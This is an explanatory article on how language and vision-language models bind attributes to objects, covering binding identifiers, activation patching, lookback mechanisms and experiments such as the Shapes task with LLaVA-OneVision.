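# Binding identifiers and position-based binding in vision-language models

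## The binding problem and how a vision-language model reads an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. To describe a scene correctly, it has to keep track of which colour, shape or other attribute belongs to which object. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call this task binding. Since 2025, several groups looking for the mechanism behind binding in vision-language models have reported abstract index vectors, many of them tied to an object's position in the image. These vectors resemble the binding identifiers that earlier work found in text-only language models.

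Suppose one image shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle. Both images contain the same features, which are red, blue, square and circle. A system that kept only a list of these features could report that something in the picture was red, but it would have to guess the colour of the square.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the same ambiguity with a red apple and a green pear, whose combined features would equally fit a green apple and a red pear. Researchers call this the "superposition catastrophe". Frank Rosenblatt pointed out a simple form of it in neural networks in 1961, and neuroscientists have debated it since the 1970s.

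A designer could avoid the ambiguity by giving every combination its own unit, such as one for red squares and another for blue squares. Ten colours and ten shapes would then take 100 units instead of 20, every further attribute would multiply the total, and a combination absent from training would have no trained unit. Neural networks seem instead to represent features such as colour and shape separately and recombine them, and *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) points to growing evidence for this. Separate representation leaves open what ties "red" to "square" in a particular image. Greff and colleagues argued that existing networks could not bind features flexibly, because training largely fixes the routes along which information moves. That objection applies less to the attention layers described below, because they route information differently for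 each input.

### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projector (also called a connector or adapter) and a language model, here called the language backbone. Many experiments on binding use Qwen2-VL, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes these models in detail.

Suppose the picture of the red square and the blue circle measures 224 by 224 pixels. Qwen2-VL cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. The vision encoder turns each patch into a vector. Attention in such encoders usually runs in both directions, so the vector for one patch can also hold information about the rest of the picture. A small network then merges each two by two block of vectors into one and passes the result to the language backbone. The 64 merged vectors are the image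 tokens, and two special tokens mark where the image begins and ends.

Each image token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels. The coloured shapes that Assouel and colleagues draw for their synthetic tests are 56 pixels wide and fill four tokens each. In text, by contrast, a word like "square" usually occupies one token or a few neighbouring ones. An index for a visual object has to be stored on several tokens at once, or outside the object's tokens.

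The language backbone receives the image tokens and the question tokens as a single sequence. A causal mask lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) explains that when the image precedes the question, as it usually does, the vectors at the image tokens cannot depend on the question. Any index the model puts on the image tokens therefore cannot depend on which object the question asks about. The model converts the final layer's vector at the last token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, so the information needed to produce an answer such as "red" must reach that last position.

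In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) measured where information about an object is stored and when it moves. They worked mainly with LLaVA 1.5, an open model that feeds 576 image tokens to its language backbone. In one test, they replaced the image tokens covering an object and the adjacent tokens, about 33 per image, with an average token. The model then failed to mention the object in 72% of the descriptions that had originally named it. When they replaced 40 random tokens instead, this happened in only 2% of cases.

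They also blocked attention from the same region to the last token while the model answered questions such as "What is on the bed?". Blocking it in the first ten layers changed nothing. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 cut performance to 82% of the original level, and blocking it in all layers cut performance to 67%. So the last token gets some of the information directly from the object's location, fairly late in the network, but much of the answer must come by other routes or from context. These tests concern naming an object, which a list of features can support, so they do not show how the model keeps two objects apart.

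### The residual stream and attention

Inside the language backbone every token has a running vector, its residual stream. Each layer computes two updates, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network, and adds both:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum as a communication channel between layers. The vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so layers can store different information in different subspaces, where it stays until a later layer removes it. A single image token could in principle carry "red", "square" and an index at once. An experimenter who knew the index vector could then subtract it and add another without changing the colour or shape. Much of the evidence in this field comes from attempts to make such a swap.

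Attention heads move information between tokens, and each layer has many heads working in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For each token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of the tokens it may attend to, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, applies an output matrix and adds the result to that token's residual stream.

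An attention head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, and its values determine what it takes. This separation would make an index useful. Suppose the image tokens of the blue circle have keys containing "object on the right" and values containing "blue". A query containing "object on the right" would then retrieve "blue", even though the query contains neither "blue" nor "circle".

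Attention also needs a way to represent the order of tokens. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key, but not the values, by angles proportional to the token's position in the sequence. Position then affects the dot product of a query and a key only through the distance between their tokens.

For images, the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL uses a two-dimensional version, described in *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025), in which half of the dimensions encode a patch's horizontal coordinate and half its vertical one. The language backbone also receives height and width coordinates for each image token. Wang and colleagues call these coordinates, which the software assigns to tokens, "position IDs". In the research on binding, the same term refers to index vectors that the model itself computes for objects.

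### Methods for finding an index

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property from an activation. To look for position information, a researcher could collect the activations at the tokens of many objects, label each object as left or right, and fit a weight matrix and an offset that predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new images, a linear operation can extract the position information from the activations. This does not establish that the model uses the information, since the outputs of later layers may not depend on it.

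Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, tests whether activations resemble one another in the pattern that a hypothesis predicts. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a comparison of distance matrices. For example, a researcher might show a model four pictures, with a red square on the left, a red square on the right, a blue circle on the left and a blue circle on the right. If a layer encodes only position, the two "left" pictures should produce similar activations, and so should the two "right" ones. If it encodes only features, the two red squares should produce similar activations, and so should the two blue circles. The researcher measures the similarity of all six pairs and correlates the results with each prediction. Repeating this at every layer shows where one code replaces another, but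 the method is correlational, like probing.

In activation patching, the experimenter intervenes on a model by saving an activation from a run on one input and using it to overwrite the corresponding activation in a run on a second input. Patching cannot trace anything the two inputs share, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that what it can trace depends on the choice of inputs. For their example prompt, "The Colosseum is in", patching from the same words in Italian locates where a model represents the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark.

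A useful pair of images for studying binding has objects that swap places. Image A shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right. Image B shows a black circle on the left and a green square on the right, so the shapes have changed both side and colour. The question in both runs is "What colour is the square?", and the correct answer is red for A and green for B. The experimenter saves the residual stream at the last token from a chosen layer in the run on B, then inserts it at the same layer and token in the run on A.

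If the answer changes to blue, the patch transferred an index. Blue does not occur in image B and is the wrong answer for image A, but it is the colour of the object on the right in A, which was the square's position in B. The inserted vector must have carried something like "the object on the right", which later layers used to look up a colour in A. If the answer changes to green, the patch transferred a colour, because the model had already retrieved the answer from B by that layer. If the answer stays red, the vector either made no difference or carried only what both runs have in common, such as the request for the colour of a square.

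The new colours make it possible to tell whether a patch transferred the colour or had no effect. If both images contained the same red square and blue circle, the answer would be red in either case. Assouel and colleagues keep the objects the same when they look for indices, where the evidence is that the model gives the features of the wrong object. They test the transfer of features with separate pairs. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, change both the colours and the queried position, so they can distinguish the outcomes within one experiment.

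Patching often shifts the logits without changing the answer, and a causal mediation score measures this shift. The score is how much the patch raises the logit of the answer the hypothesis predicts, relative to the logit of the original answer. Suppose the original answer is red and the hypothesis predicts blue. If red's logit is 4 higher than blue's before the patch and 3 lower afterwards, the score is 3 − (−4) = 7.

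A patch usually moves a whole activation, with everything in it. Mean-difference vectors are an attempt to isolate the index. The researcher averages the activations for many objects on the left, does the same for many objects on the right, and subtracts one average from the other. If colours and shapes vary in the same way in both groups, they cancel out, and what remains is the difference that goes with position. To turn a "left" activation h into a "right" one, the researcher computes

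h′ = h + α(d_right − d_left)

where d_right and d_left are the two averages and α sets the strength of the change. Adding a chosen vector in this way is called steering. When the model then answers as if the two objects had exchanged places, the vector has done the work of an index. The averaging is only as good as the set of images, however. If the objects on the left also happened to be larger, the vector would contain size as well.

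### Label, rank or location

The answer "blue" in the patching example rules out only that the transferred vector carried the colour itself. The vector could equally have encoded "the object on the right" or "the second object". An index that is independent of content could take any of three forms, which differ in what a model could do with them.

Tokens that share an arbitrary label belong together, and the label carries no other information. A model could use it to match "red" with "square", but could not work out from two labels which object is further left. A rank is a place in a sequence, such as first or second from the left, and a model could use it to answer questions about what comes before or after. A location is where the object lies in the image. A model could use two locations to derive a direction and perhaps a distance.

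Changing the image separates them, at least in principle:

| Change to the image | Arbitrary label | Rank from the left | Location in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object slides sideways without passing another | Need not change | Stays the same | Changes |
| A new object appears to its left | Need not change | Goes up by one | Stays the same |
| Another object takes its exact place | Need not change | Stays the same | Stays the same |

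The last column describes absolute location, measured against the frame of the picture. Location relative to the other objects is closer to a rank. In a two-by-two grid of objects, the four relative positions (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) correspond one to one to the ranks the objects would have if the model counted along the rows. With two objects side by side, even absolute location and rank coincide, because the left one is always first. Many experiments use such simple scenes because they make clean pairs for patching.

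The published terms also leave unclear whether a given vector is a label, a rank or a location. Assouel and colleagues call their position IDs spatial indices but number them 0 and 1, while Cui and colleagues describe the same finding as evidence of "ordering information". Which interpretation the evidence supports depends on which arrangements of objects the experimenters compared.

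## Binding identifiers in text-only language models

Researchers first found index vectors for binding in text-only models. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that a language model adds an abstract vector, called a binding identifier or binding ID, to its activations for an entity and for the attribute that belongs to it. In their account, the model answers a question about an entity by retrieving the attribute with the matching ID. Later work has disputed what the ID encodes and how much of the retrieval it explains.

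### Two people and two countries

Feng and Steinhardt's main task uses pairs of sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". The question is "Which city does Bob live in?", and the answer is Bangkok. Nothing in the training data could tell the model where this particular Bob lives, so the activations for this text must somehow link "Bob" to "Thailand". Under the hypothesis, the activations at the four important words are sums:

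Alice: f(Alice) + e₀

France: f(France) + a₀

Bob: f(Bob) + e₁

Thailand: f(Thailand) + a₁

The content vector f depends only on the word. The vectors e₀ and a₀ both represent the first binding ID, and e₁ and a₁ both represent the second. The vector for an ID may differ between a name and a country, as long as later layers can match the two.

Feng and Steinhardt used patching to test the hypothesis's predictions, mostly on LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta. The first prediction is factorizability, meaning that the activation at a word holds all the information the model needs about that word. Suppose a second text puts Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan. The experimenter copies the activations at "Italy", from every layer, over those at "France" and leaves the activations at "Bob" and "Thailand" unchanged. "Italy" was also the first country in its text, so its activations carry the same ID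 as those at "France", and the model should now answer that Alice lives in Rome. LLaMA-30B behaved this way. When the experimenters replaced the name as well, the model answered correctly about the new person and did not clearly favor any answer about the old one.

A model could pass this test without any ID by looking up the country at the right position in the text. To rule that out, Feng and Steinhardt changed the angles of the rotary position embedding, which changed a word's apparent position without altering its residual stream. They gradually swapped the apparent positions of the two names, and did the same with the countries. If the model bound words by position, its answers should have switched. The answer probabilities hardly changed when the names moved and changed a little when the countries moved. A country that moved later in the text became somewhat more likely as an answer,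 whichever person the question named, so they treated this as a general bias and not as binding.

The test for this property, position independence, shows that the model does not rely on the words' places in the text during retrieval. It does not show how the model assigned the IDs, and "Alice" may well have received e₀ because she came first.

The most direct test changes the ID alone. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to compute the mean-difference vector between second and first countries, an estimate of a₁ − a₀. They added this vector at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", so that France now carried Bob's ID. They did the same for the names, and then for countries and names together, which should restore the original pairs. The table gives the model's accuracy measured against the original text, after a calibration that removes general preferences for particular answers.

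| Vectors exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Between the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Between the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Between both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of equal length, between both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

An accuracy near zero means that the model reliably gave the other person's city. The random-vector control shows that the switch depends on the direction of the change, not just its size. In a harder version with LLaMA-65B, the question included the favourite colour of the person living in Paris, and the model had to work out Alice's favourite colour. Exchanging the vectors on one side cut accuracy from 0.73 and 0.79 to about 0.25, and exchanging them on both sides brought it back to 0.71 and 0.77. The altered binding therefore also affected further steps of reasoning.

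Every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model that Feng and Steinhardt tested showed the effect, and it grew stronger with size. The vectors also worked outside the task that produced them. In a test with three people and three countries, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, vectors from the same task gave 0.88 and vectors from a task about favourite foods gave 0.80. Vectors from a task about coloured shapes, which other researchers later adapted to images, gave 0.71. Random vectors gave 0.31. Vectors from a variant that listed both names before both countries gave 0.87, so the ID does not just mark items as belonging to the same sentence.

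An exception was a multiple-choice task in which a model had to associate the label "A" with "Negative" and "C" with "Positive". Tulu-13B stored the label and the option together in the activations at the end of the option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. A model can evidently bind without an abstract ID, so researchers cannot assume that it will use one in a new kind of task.

### The binding subspace and propositional probes

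Binding IDs seem to occupy a continuous subspace rather than form a fixed set of tags. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs in a text with various linear combinations of the difference vectors. Most combinations worked as IDs, including some with negative coefficients, provided that the two pairs received vectors far enough apart. When the vectors were close, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level. The distance between two IDs therefore seems to determine how well the model can tell the pairs apart.

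Difference vectors do not reveal how the ID on a name relates to the ID on a country. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for a matrix H that would make eᵢᵀHaⱼ large only when i = j. They started from a text about two people in Tulu-2-13B and moved both IDs to their midpoint, which left the model guessing. They then added a vector x to the first name and subtracted it from the second, and did the same with a vector y for the attributes. Let F(x, y) be the average probability of the correct answer. With x and y at zero, F is 0.5. It should rise only if x and y match, meaning that the model treats them as expressing the same ID. The mixed second derivatives of F form a matrix, the Hessian, that shows which directions match:

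H ≈ ∇ₓ∇ᵧF(x, y)

The 50 most important of its 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap the bindings of any two of three people, although the method had used only texts about two people. Random subspaces could not do this. A subspace fitted by gradient descent to two-person texts could swap the bindings of the first two people but not those of the second and third.

Feng and colleagues used the subspace to score how strongly any two tokens are bound, and built propositional probes on that score. Simple classifiers first pick out the names, countries, foods and occupations in the activations. For each attribute, the method finds the name with the highest binding score and outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). On texts made from templates, it recovered all six propositions exactly in 97% of cases. The figure fell to 55% when another model had rewritten the texts as short stories, and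 to 26% when it had translated the stories into Spanish. Part of that loss came from classifier errors rather than binding, since the food classifier was right only 58% of the time on the Spanish texts. With a random subspace, the method produced no exact matches.

They also put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the templated texts. When they then questioned the model directly, it gave all six facts correctly in only 7% of cases, but the probes still recovered all six from its activations in 98%.

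When a third person was added, the score did not clearly separate the second person's tokens from the third's, even though exchanging their vectors worked. Feng and colleagues also found that the subspace partly captured the relative order of the tokens, which an arbitrary label would not be expected to encode.

### An index that counts

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the index mainly encodes order. Their texts place seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. The model then has to complete "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in this phrase and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes were arranged along one direction in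 the order they were mentioned, regardless of their letters. They call a box's place in this order its ordering ID.

Dai and colleagues then shifted the activation for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. The model's answer was "stone" after one step and "map" after two. The third step gave "map" again instead of the fourth object, a coat, and steps four to six gave the fifth, sixth and seventh objects. The repetition is consistent with a code in which each rank covers a range of values, so that a step can fall short of the next range or skip it. Dai and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

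Words in a text have both a rank and a distance from the start, and two tests separated these. In the first, filler such as "I will find out that" before the text moved every box later without changing the order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with rank and hardly at all with the length of the filler. In the second, the token position stayed fixed while the rank varied, and the ordered pattern remained.

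The direction also does not depend on any actual relation between the words. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the coffee and Box Z were merely "scattered around", the ranks of objects and boxes still corresponded almost as well as before. With one object per box, a model that only counted would give the same result as one that binds, so they also put seven objects in two, three or five boxes, where the count of objects no longer agreed with the count of boxes. Objects still tended to lie closer along the direction to their own box than to others. Counting alone would not predict this, so the index must at least partly follow the grouping in the text.

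The experiment examined only the activations in the question, so it could not show how the model creates the index while reading the text or how it uses the index afterwards.

### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) traced that process from beginning to end. In its stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question asks what one of them believes a container holds. The paper explains the model's answers by a repeated operation called a lookback.

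In a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits on an earlier token next to some useful content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. The pointer shapes that token's query and the address shapes the earlier token's key. The two match, and attention brings the payload forward. For the question about Carla and her cup, Llama-3-70B-Instruct goes through these steps:

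1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for each character and container carry ordering IDs, here "second character" and "second container".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" holds copies of both IDs as an address. It also holds its own ordering ID, "second drink", as the payload.
3. By layer 34, the last token of the prompt has received copies of the character's and container's IDs from the question. They serve as a pointer, and attention retrieves "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
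4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last token holds "second drink" but not yet the drink itself.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, "second drink" serves as a new pointer, and attention retrieves "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

The evidence for the last two steps comes from a patch at the final token. The second story in each pair had the characters and containers in reverse order and contained new drinks, so its correct answer was, for example, tea. When Prakash and colleagues patched from layers after 56, the original story's answer changed from coffee to tea in all 80 cases. When they patched from layers 34 to 52, it changed to beer. Beer was wrong for both stories, but it was the first drink in the original, just as tea was the first drink in the second story, so the patch must have transferred the drink's rank. Prakash and colleagues also report results from Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

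With two characters, though, "first" and "second" could be arbitrary labels that the model always assigns in the same order. The longer lists of Dai and colleagues support the name "ordering ID" better than these stories do. It is also not settled which vectors in the model hold these IDs. In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, the blogger jackransome trained probes on two parts of the lookback mechanism. One set of probes found an ordered curve of IDs, but interventions on it did not affect the mechanism. A search by gradient descent found a different subspace where interventions did affect the mechanism.

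### Three ways to retrieve an answer

The clearest evidence for retrieval by position comes from experiments with two or three groups of words. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to 20 groups and found that position was then only part of the explanation. The paper distinguishes three mechanisms by the information that reaches the last token before the model retrieves its answer. In the positional mechanism, this information is the group's place in the list. In the lexical mechanism, it is the word in the question, which the model uses to look for the group that contains it. In the reflexive mechanism, it is a pointer to the answer word itself, which attention follows to that word in the text.

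A pair of texts can separate them. In the original, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenter patches the last token from the second run into the first, at the last layer before retrieval. Each mechanism leads to a different answer:

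| Mechanism | What the patch transfers | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second group" | Jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| No effect | Nothing that matters | Tea |

"Pie" is also the correct answer in the second text, so the patch might have copied the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by replacing "pie" in the second text with "cod", which does not occur in the original. Patching at the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The vector at the earlier layer therefore held a pointer that needed a matching word in the text.

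With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone for the first and last groups, but it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers for groups in the middle. Many of the other answers named a group near the position that the patch had transferred, as though the index had become imprecise. As the list grew from 3 to 20 groups, the positional mechanism became steadily weaker in the middle. Linear probes also had more difficulty telling the middle positions apart in longer lists.

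The answer's position within its group determines which of the other mechanisms the model uses instead. If the answer comes last, as "tea" does in "Tim loves tea", the model relies mostly on the lexical mechanism, because the token "tea" can hold information about Tim. This mechanism can't answer "Who loves tea?", because the causal mask prevents the token "Tim" from holding information about the later token "tea". The model has to rely on a pointer to "Tim" that it stored on a later word. When the answer is in the middle of a group of three, the model uses both mechanisms.

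Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of each group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate, and each square bracket equals one if its condition holds and zero otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, with a width σ that depends on p. The lexical and reflexive weights vary with the group. When fitted to Gemma-2-2B, the formula scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means its predicted probabilities are identical to the model's. A version with only the positional signal and no spread around p scored 0.44, worse than the 0.5 for assigning every group the same probability. Keeping all three signals but removing the spread gave about 0.85.

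These figures come from patches that make the signals disagree. In an ordinary run the signals point to the same group, and when the positional signal was aligned with one of the others, the model consistently gave the right answer. A weak positional index in the middle of a list therefore need not cause errors if another signal can compensate. The pattern held in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Within the Qwen family the positional mechanism was more effective in larger models, so the 20% from a small Gemma model may understate the mechanism's role in large ones.

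### Revisions in 2026

All of these accounts give each entity a single index. If a text says that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, an index for "the second person" can't distinguish Austin from Berlin. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found two indices in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, one for the entity and one for the relation. In the middle layers, the activations at the attribute words form a rough grid, with "Berlin" in the cell for the second person and the second relation. Moving the activation at "Berlin" across the grid changed the model's score for that answer, and the score was highest in the correct cell. Disturbing the same activations in a random subspace had little or no effect.

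The new results both support and qualify the idea of rank. The grid largely kept its form when the attributes of later people were shuffled but the first person's sentence still introduced the relations in the same order. This suggests that the relation index follows the order of introduction more than the order of the words. But relations with similar meanings also lay close together, so the index is not entirely independent of content. The grid's position also varied with subject matter, such as cities or occupations, and a map of the grid fitted to one subject transferred well to another only after the shift was corrected.

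The texts in these experiments describe fixed facts, whereas *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines texts in which a series of operations changes the contents of boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of the overall state at the final token. This fits the lookback account, in which the model stores information at the words where it arose and retrieves only what a question requires.

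### Predictions for images

If vision-language models use binding IDs as Feng and Steinhardt describe them, swapping the IDs on the image tokens of a red square and a blue circle should make the model call the square blue. The swap would have to cover all of each object's tokens, and random vectors of the same length should have no effect.

An index based on rank should not change when empty space is added to an image, just as it does not change when filler words are added to text. Text has only one order but an image does not, so a model would need either a fixed path through the image, such as along the rows, or separate ranks for rows and columns. The grid found in 2026 shows that a language model can hold two indices at once, although neither was spatial.

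If the model uses lookbacks, the last token should hold the index in the middle layers and the colour only in later ones. In the example from the previous section, where the patch came from an image with a green square on the right, patching middle layers should produce "blue", the counterpart of "beer", and patching late layers should produce "green", the counterpart of "tea".

That example cannot reveal lexical retrieval because both questions ask about the square. A patch that transferred "square" would leave the answer red, the same as with no patch. Separating the mechanisms would require at least three objects and a question about a different shape in the second run. Lexical retrieval might be more useful for images than for text. The vision encoder usually has no causal mask, so all the tokens of an object can hold both its colour and its shape, and the model would have less need for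 reflexive pointers.

If the positional index blurs in images as it does in long lists, it should become less reliable as the number of objects grows, especially for objects near the middle of whatever order the model uses. When the other signals don't compensate, the model should tend to report the colour of a neighbouring object.

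## The Shapes experiment, which links objects in an image to items in a text

In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) repeated Feng and Steinhardt's tests on a vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They asked the model which item in an accompanying text belonged to an object in the image, so it had to bind across the image and the text.

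### The task and the hypothesis

Each image in the Shapes task shows two 3D objects of different shapes and colours. In the paper's example, they are a green sphere and a red cube, and the text reads "The green object contains item P. The red object contains item I." The question is "Which item does the sphere contain?", and the answer is P. The text never mentions a sphere, so the model has to use the image to connect the sphere to "the green object" and then to item P. The items are random letters, so they give no hint about the object. The task uses four shapes and six colours, and the objects always occupy the same places in the image.

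The hypothesis extends the sums that Feng and Steinhardt proposed for text. With the sphere as object 0 and the cube as object 1, the activations are:

sphere's image tokens: f_O(sphere) + b_O(0)

"green": f_C(green) + b_C(0)

"item P": f_I(P) + b_I(0)

cube's image tokens: f_O(cube) + b_O(1)

"red": f_C(red) + b_C(1)

"item I": f_I(I) + b_I(1)

As in the text-only account, the f vectors carry content. The vectors b_O(0), b_C(0) and b_I(0) together form one binding ID. To answer the question, the model picks the item whose binding vector matches the sphere's.

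In each test, the experimenters save the image and text activations from every layer, change some of them, and freeze the result before asking the question. Because the activations are frozen, changing the sphere's tokens cannot affect how the model reads "the green object", which it has already processed. The tests therefore show how the model retrieves a binding but not how it first makes one.

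### Adapting the tests to images

LLaVA-OneVision cuts an image into several crops at different scales and encodes each crop separately. Each object in the Shapes task appears in two crops and fills a block of 5 by 5 tokens in each. The experimenters changed both blocks because the model could still use the unchanged copy if they changed only one.

They also found that the interventions worked best with a margin of three tokens on every side of the object. This margin enlarges the block from 25 tokens to 121 (11 by 11), about four fifths of which lie outside the object. The paper reports no results for narrower margins, so the experiment locates the index only within this block, not specifically on the object. The distinction matters because Cui and colleagues later found position information in background tokens too.

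### Replacing the activations of an object or a word

The first test checks for factorizability. For example, a second image might show a yellow cone and a purple cylinder, with text that puts item B in the yellow object and item R in the purple one. The experimenters replace the sphere's activations with the cone's. The cone was object 0 in its own image, so its activations should carry the same ID as the sphere's, and the model should answer that the cone contains P.

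The table shows how strongly the model preferred P to I. Each figure is the average log-probability of P minus that of I, calculated from the paper's results, so positive figures mean the model preferred P on average. The table uses the running example's names for the objects.

| Question about | No change | Sphere replaced by cone | Cube replaced by cylinder | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
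| Sphere | 4.30 | 0.28 | 4.14 | −0.12 |
| Cube | −4.54 | −4.42 | −1.68 | −1.43 |
| Cone | −0.51 | 3.82 | −0.37 | 3.86 |
| Cylinder | −0.43 | −0.40 | −4.09 | −4.14 |

With natural logarithms, a difference of 4.30 makes P about 70 times as likely as I. Before the change, the model gave P and I similar probabilities when the question named a cone, which was not in the image. After the change, P's advantage over I was almost as large for the cone as it had been for the sphere.

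The cone is yellow, but the text still attributes P to "the green object". If the model had used a tag such as "green" or "sphere" to find the item, it should not have linked the cone to P. This is good evidence that the link between object and item does not depend on colour or shape.

However, the separation is incomplete. When the cylinder replaced the cube but the question was still about the cube, the model still favored the cube's old item by 1.68, compared with about 0.5 for shapes that had never been in the image. Some information about the cube must have survived outside the replaced tokens, perhaps in the text or elsewhere in the image. Saravanan and colleagues do not discuss this remaining preference.

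Replacing the items also worked as predicted. When the activations at "item B" replaced those at "item P", the average log-probability of B as the sphere's item rose from −15.29 to −9.30, and P's fell from −9.29 to −12.77. Replacing "green" with "yellow" left the scores for P and I almost unchanged. The hypothesis predicts this because the question names a shape and both colour words carry the same ID.

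Even the correct letter has a low probability in these results. A log-probability of −9.29 corresponds to a probability of less than one in 10,000, and the paper does not explain why it is so low. The paper counts an answer as correct if the right letter scores higher than the other letter in the text, so its accuracy figures don't measure how often the model would write the right letter.

### Moving the tokens in the sequence

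To test position independence, the experimenters changed the rotary position embedding, as in the text-only experiments. They raised the apparent sequence position of one object's tokens and lowered the other's, continuing past the point where the objects swapped places. The shifts ranged from −30 to 120 positions. They did the same with the items and the colour words, using shifts from −3 to 9. The model preferred the correct item throughout.

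This makes it unlikely that the model retrieves the answer by matching the first object in the sequence with the first item.

### Exchanging only the binding vectors

The final test changes only the ID, again with mean-difference vectors. For the objects, the experimenters compared pairs of samples in which the same object has different IDs:

Δ_O = b_O(1) − b_O(0) ≈ average of (activation as object 1 − activation as object 0)

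They estimated Δ_C for the colour words and Δ_I for the items in the same way. For these estimates they used a separate set of shapes, colours and letters, including pyramids, pink objects and lowercase letters. Success on spheres and cubes would show that the vectors do not depend on the particular objects used to estimate them.

The experimenters added Δ_O to object 0 and subtracted it from object 1 to swap the objects' IDs. The table gives accuracy measured against the original pairs.

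| Vectors exchanged | Question about object 0 | Question about object 1 | Same test with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Objects | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 for both |
| Items | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 for both |
| Colours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 for both |
| Objects and items | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 for both |
| Objects, items and colours | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 for both |

Exchanging the objects' vectors gives the sphere ID 1, which matches item I, so the model's answer should be that the sphere contains I. Exchanging the items' vectors should produce the same answer, because the sphere keeps ID 0 and item I now has ID 0 too. If the changes had merely damaged the activations, accuracy would have been at chance, about 0.5, instead of near zero.

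When the experimenters exchange both sets, the sphere and item P both carry ID 1, so they match again and the model gives its original answer. This result is hard to explain if each change simply pushes the model towards the wrong letter, because two such changes would probably not cancel out.

Random vectors of the same length had no effect, as in the text-only experiments. The paper does not state the number of test samples. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 20 samples, so 0.05 and 0.95 may each reflect a single exception.

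The colour results are weaker evidence than they look. The hypothesis predicts no effect, because the question names a shape and asks for its item, and those two still match. But there would also be no effect if the colour words carried no binding vector, or if the estimate of Δ_C were wrong. A better test would be to ask which item the green object contains. If the colour words carry IDs, exchanging those IDs should then reverse the answer. The experiment supports an index shared by the image tokens and the items, but it doesn't show that the colour words share it too.

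### "Object 1" or "the object in this place"

Saravanan and colleagues conclude that the model gives each object its own binding ID, which the object's image tokens share with the words that refer to it. The reversals support the claim that some index links the image tokens to the words, but they do not show what the index encodes.

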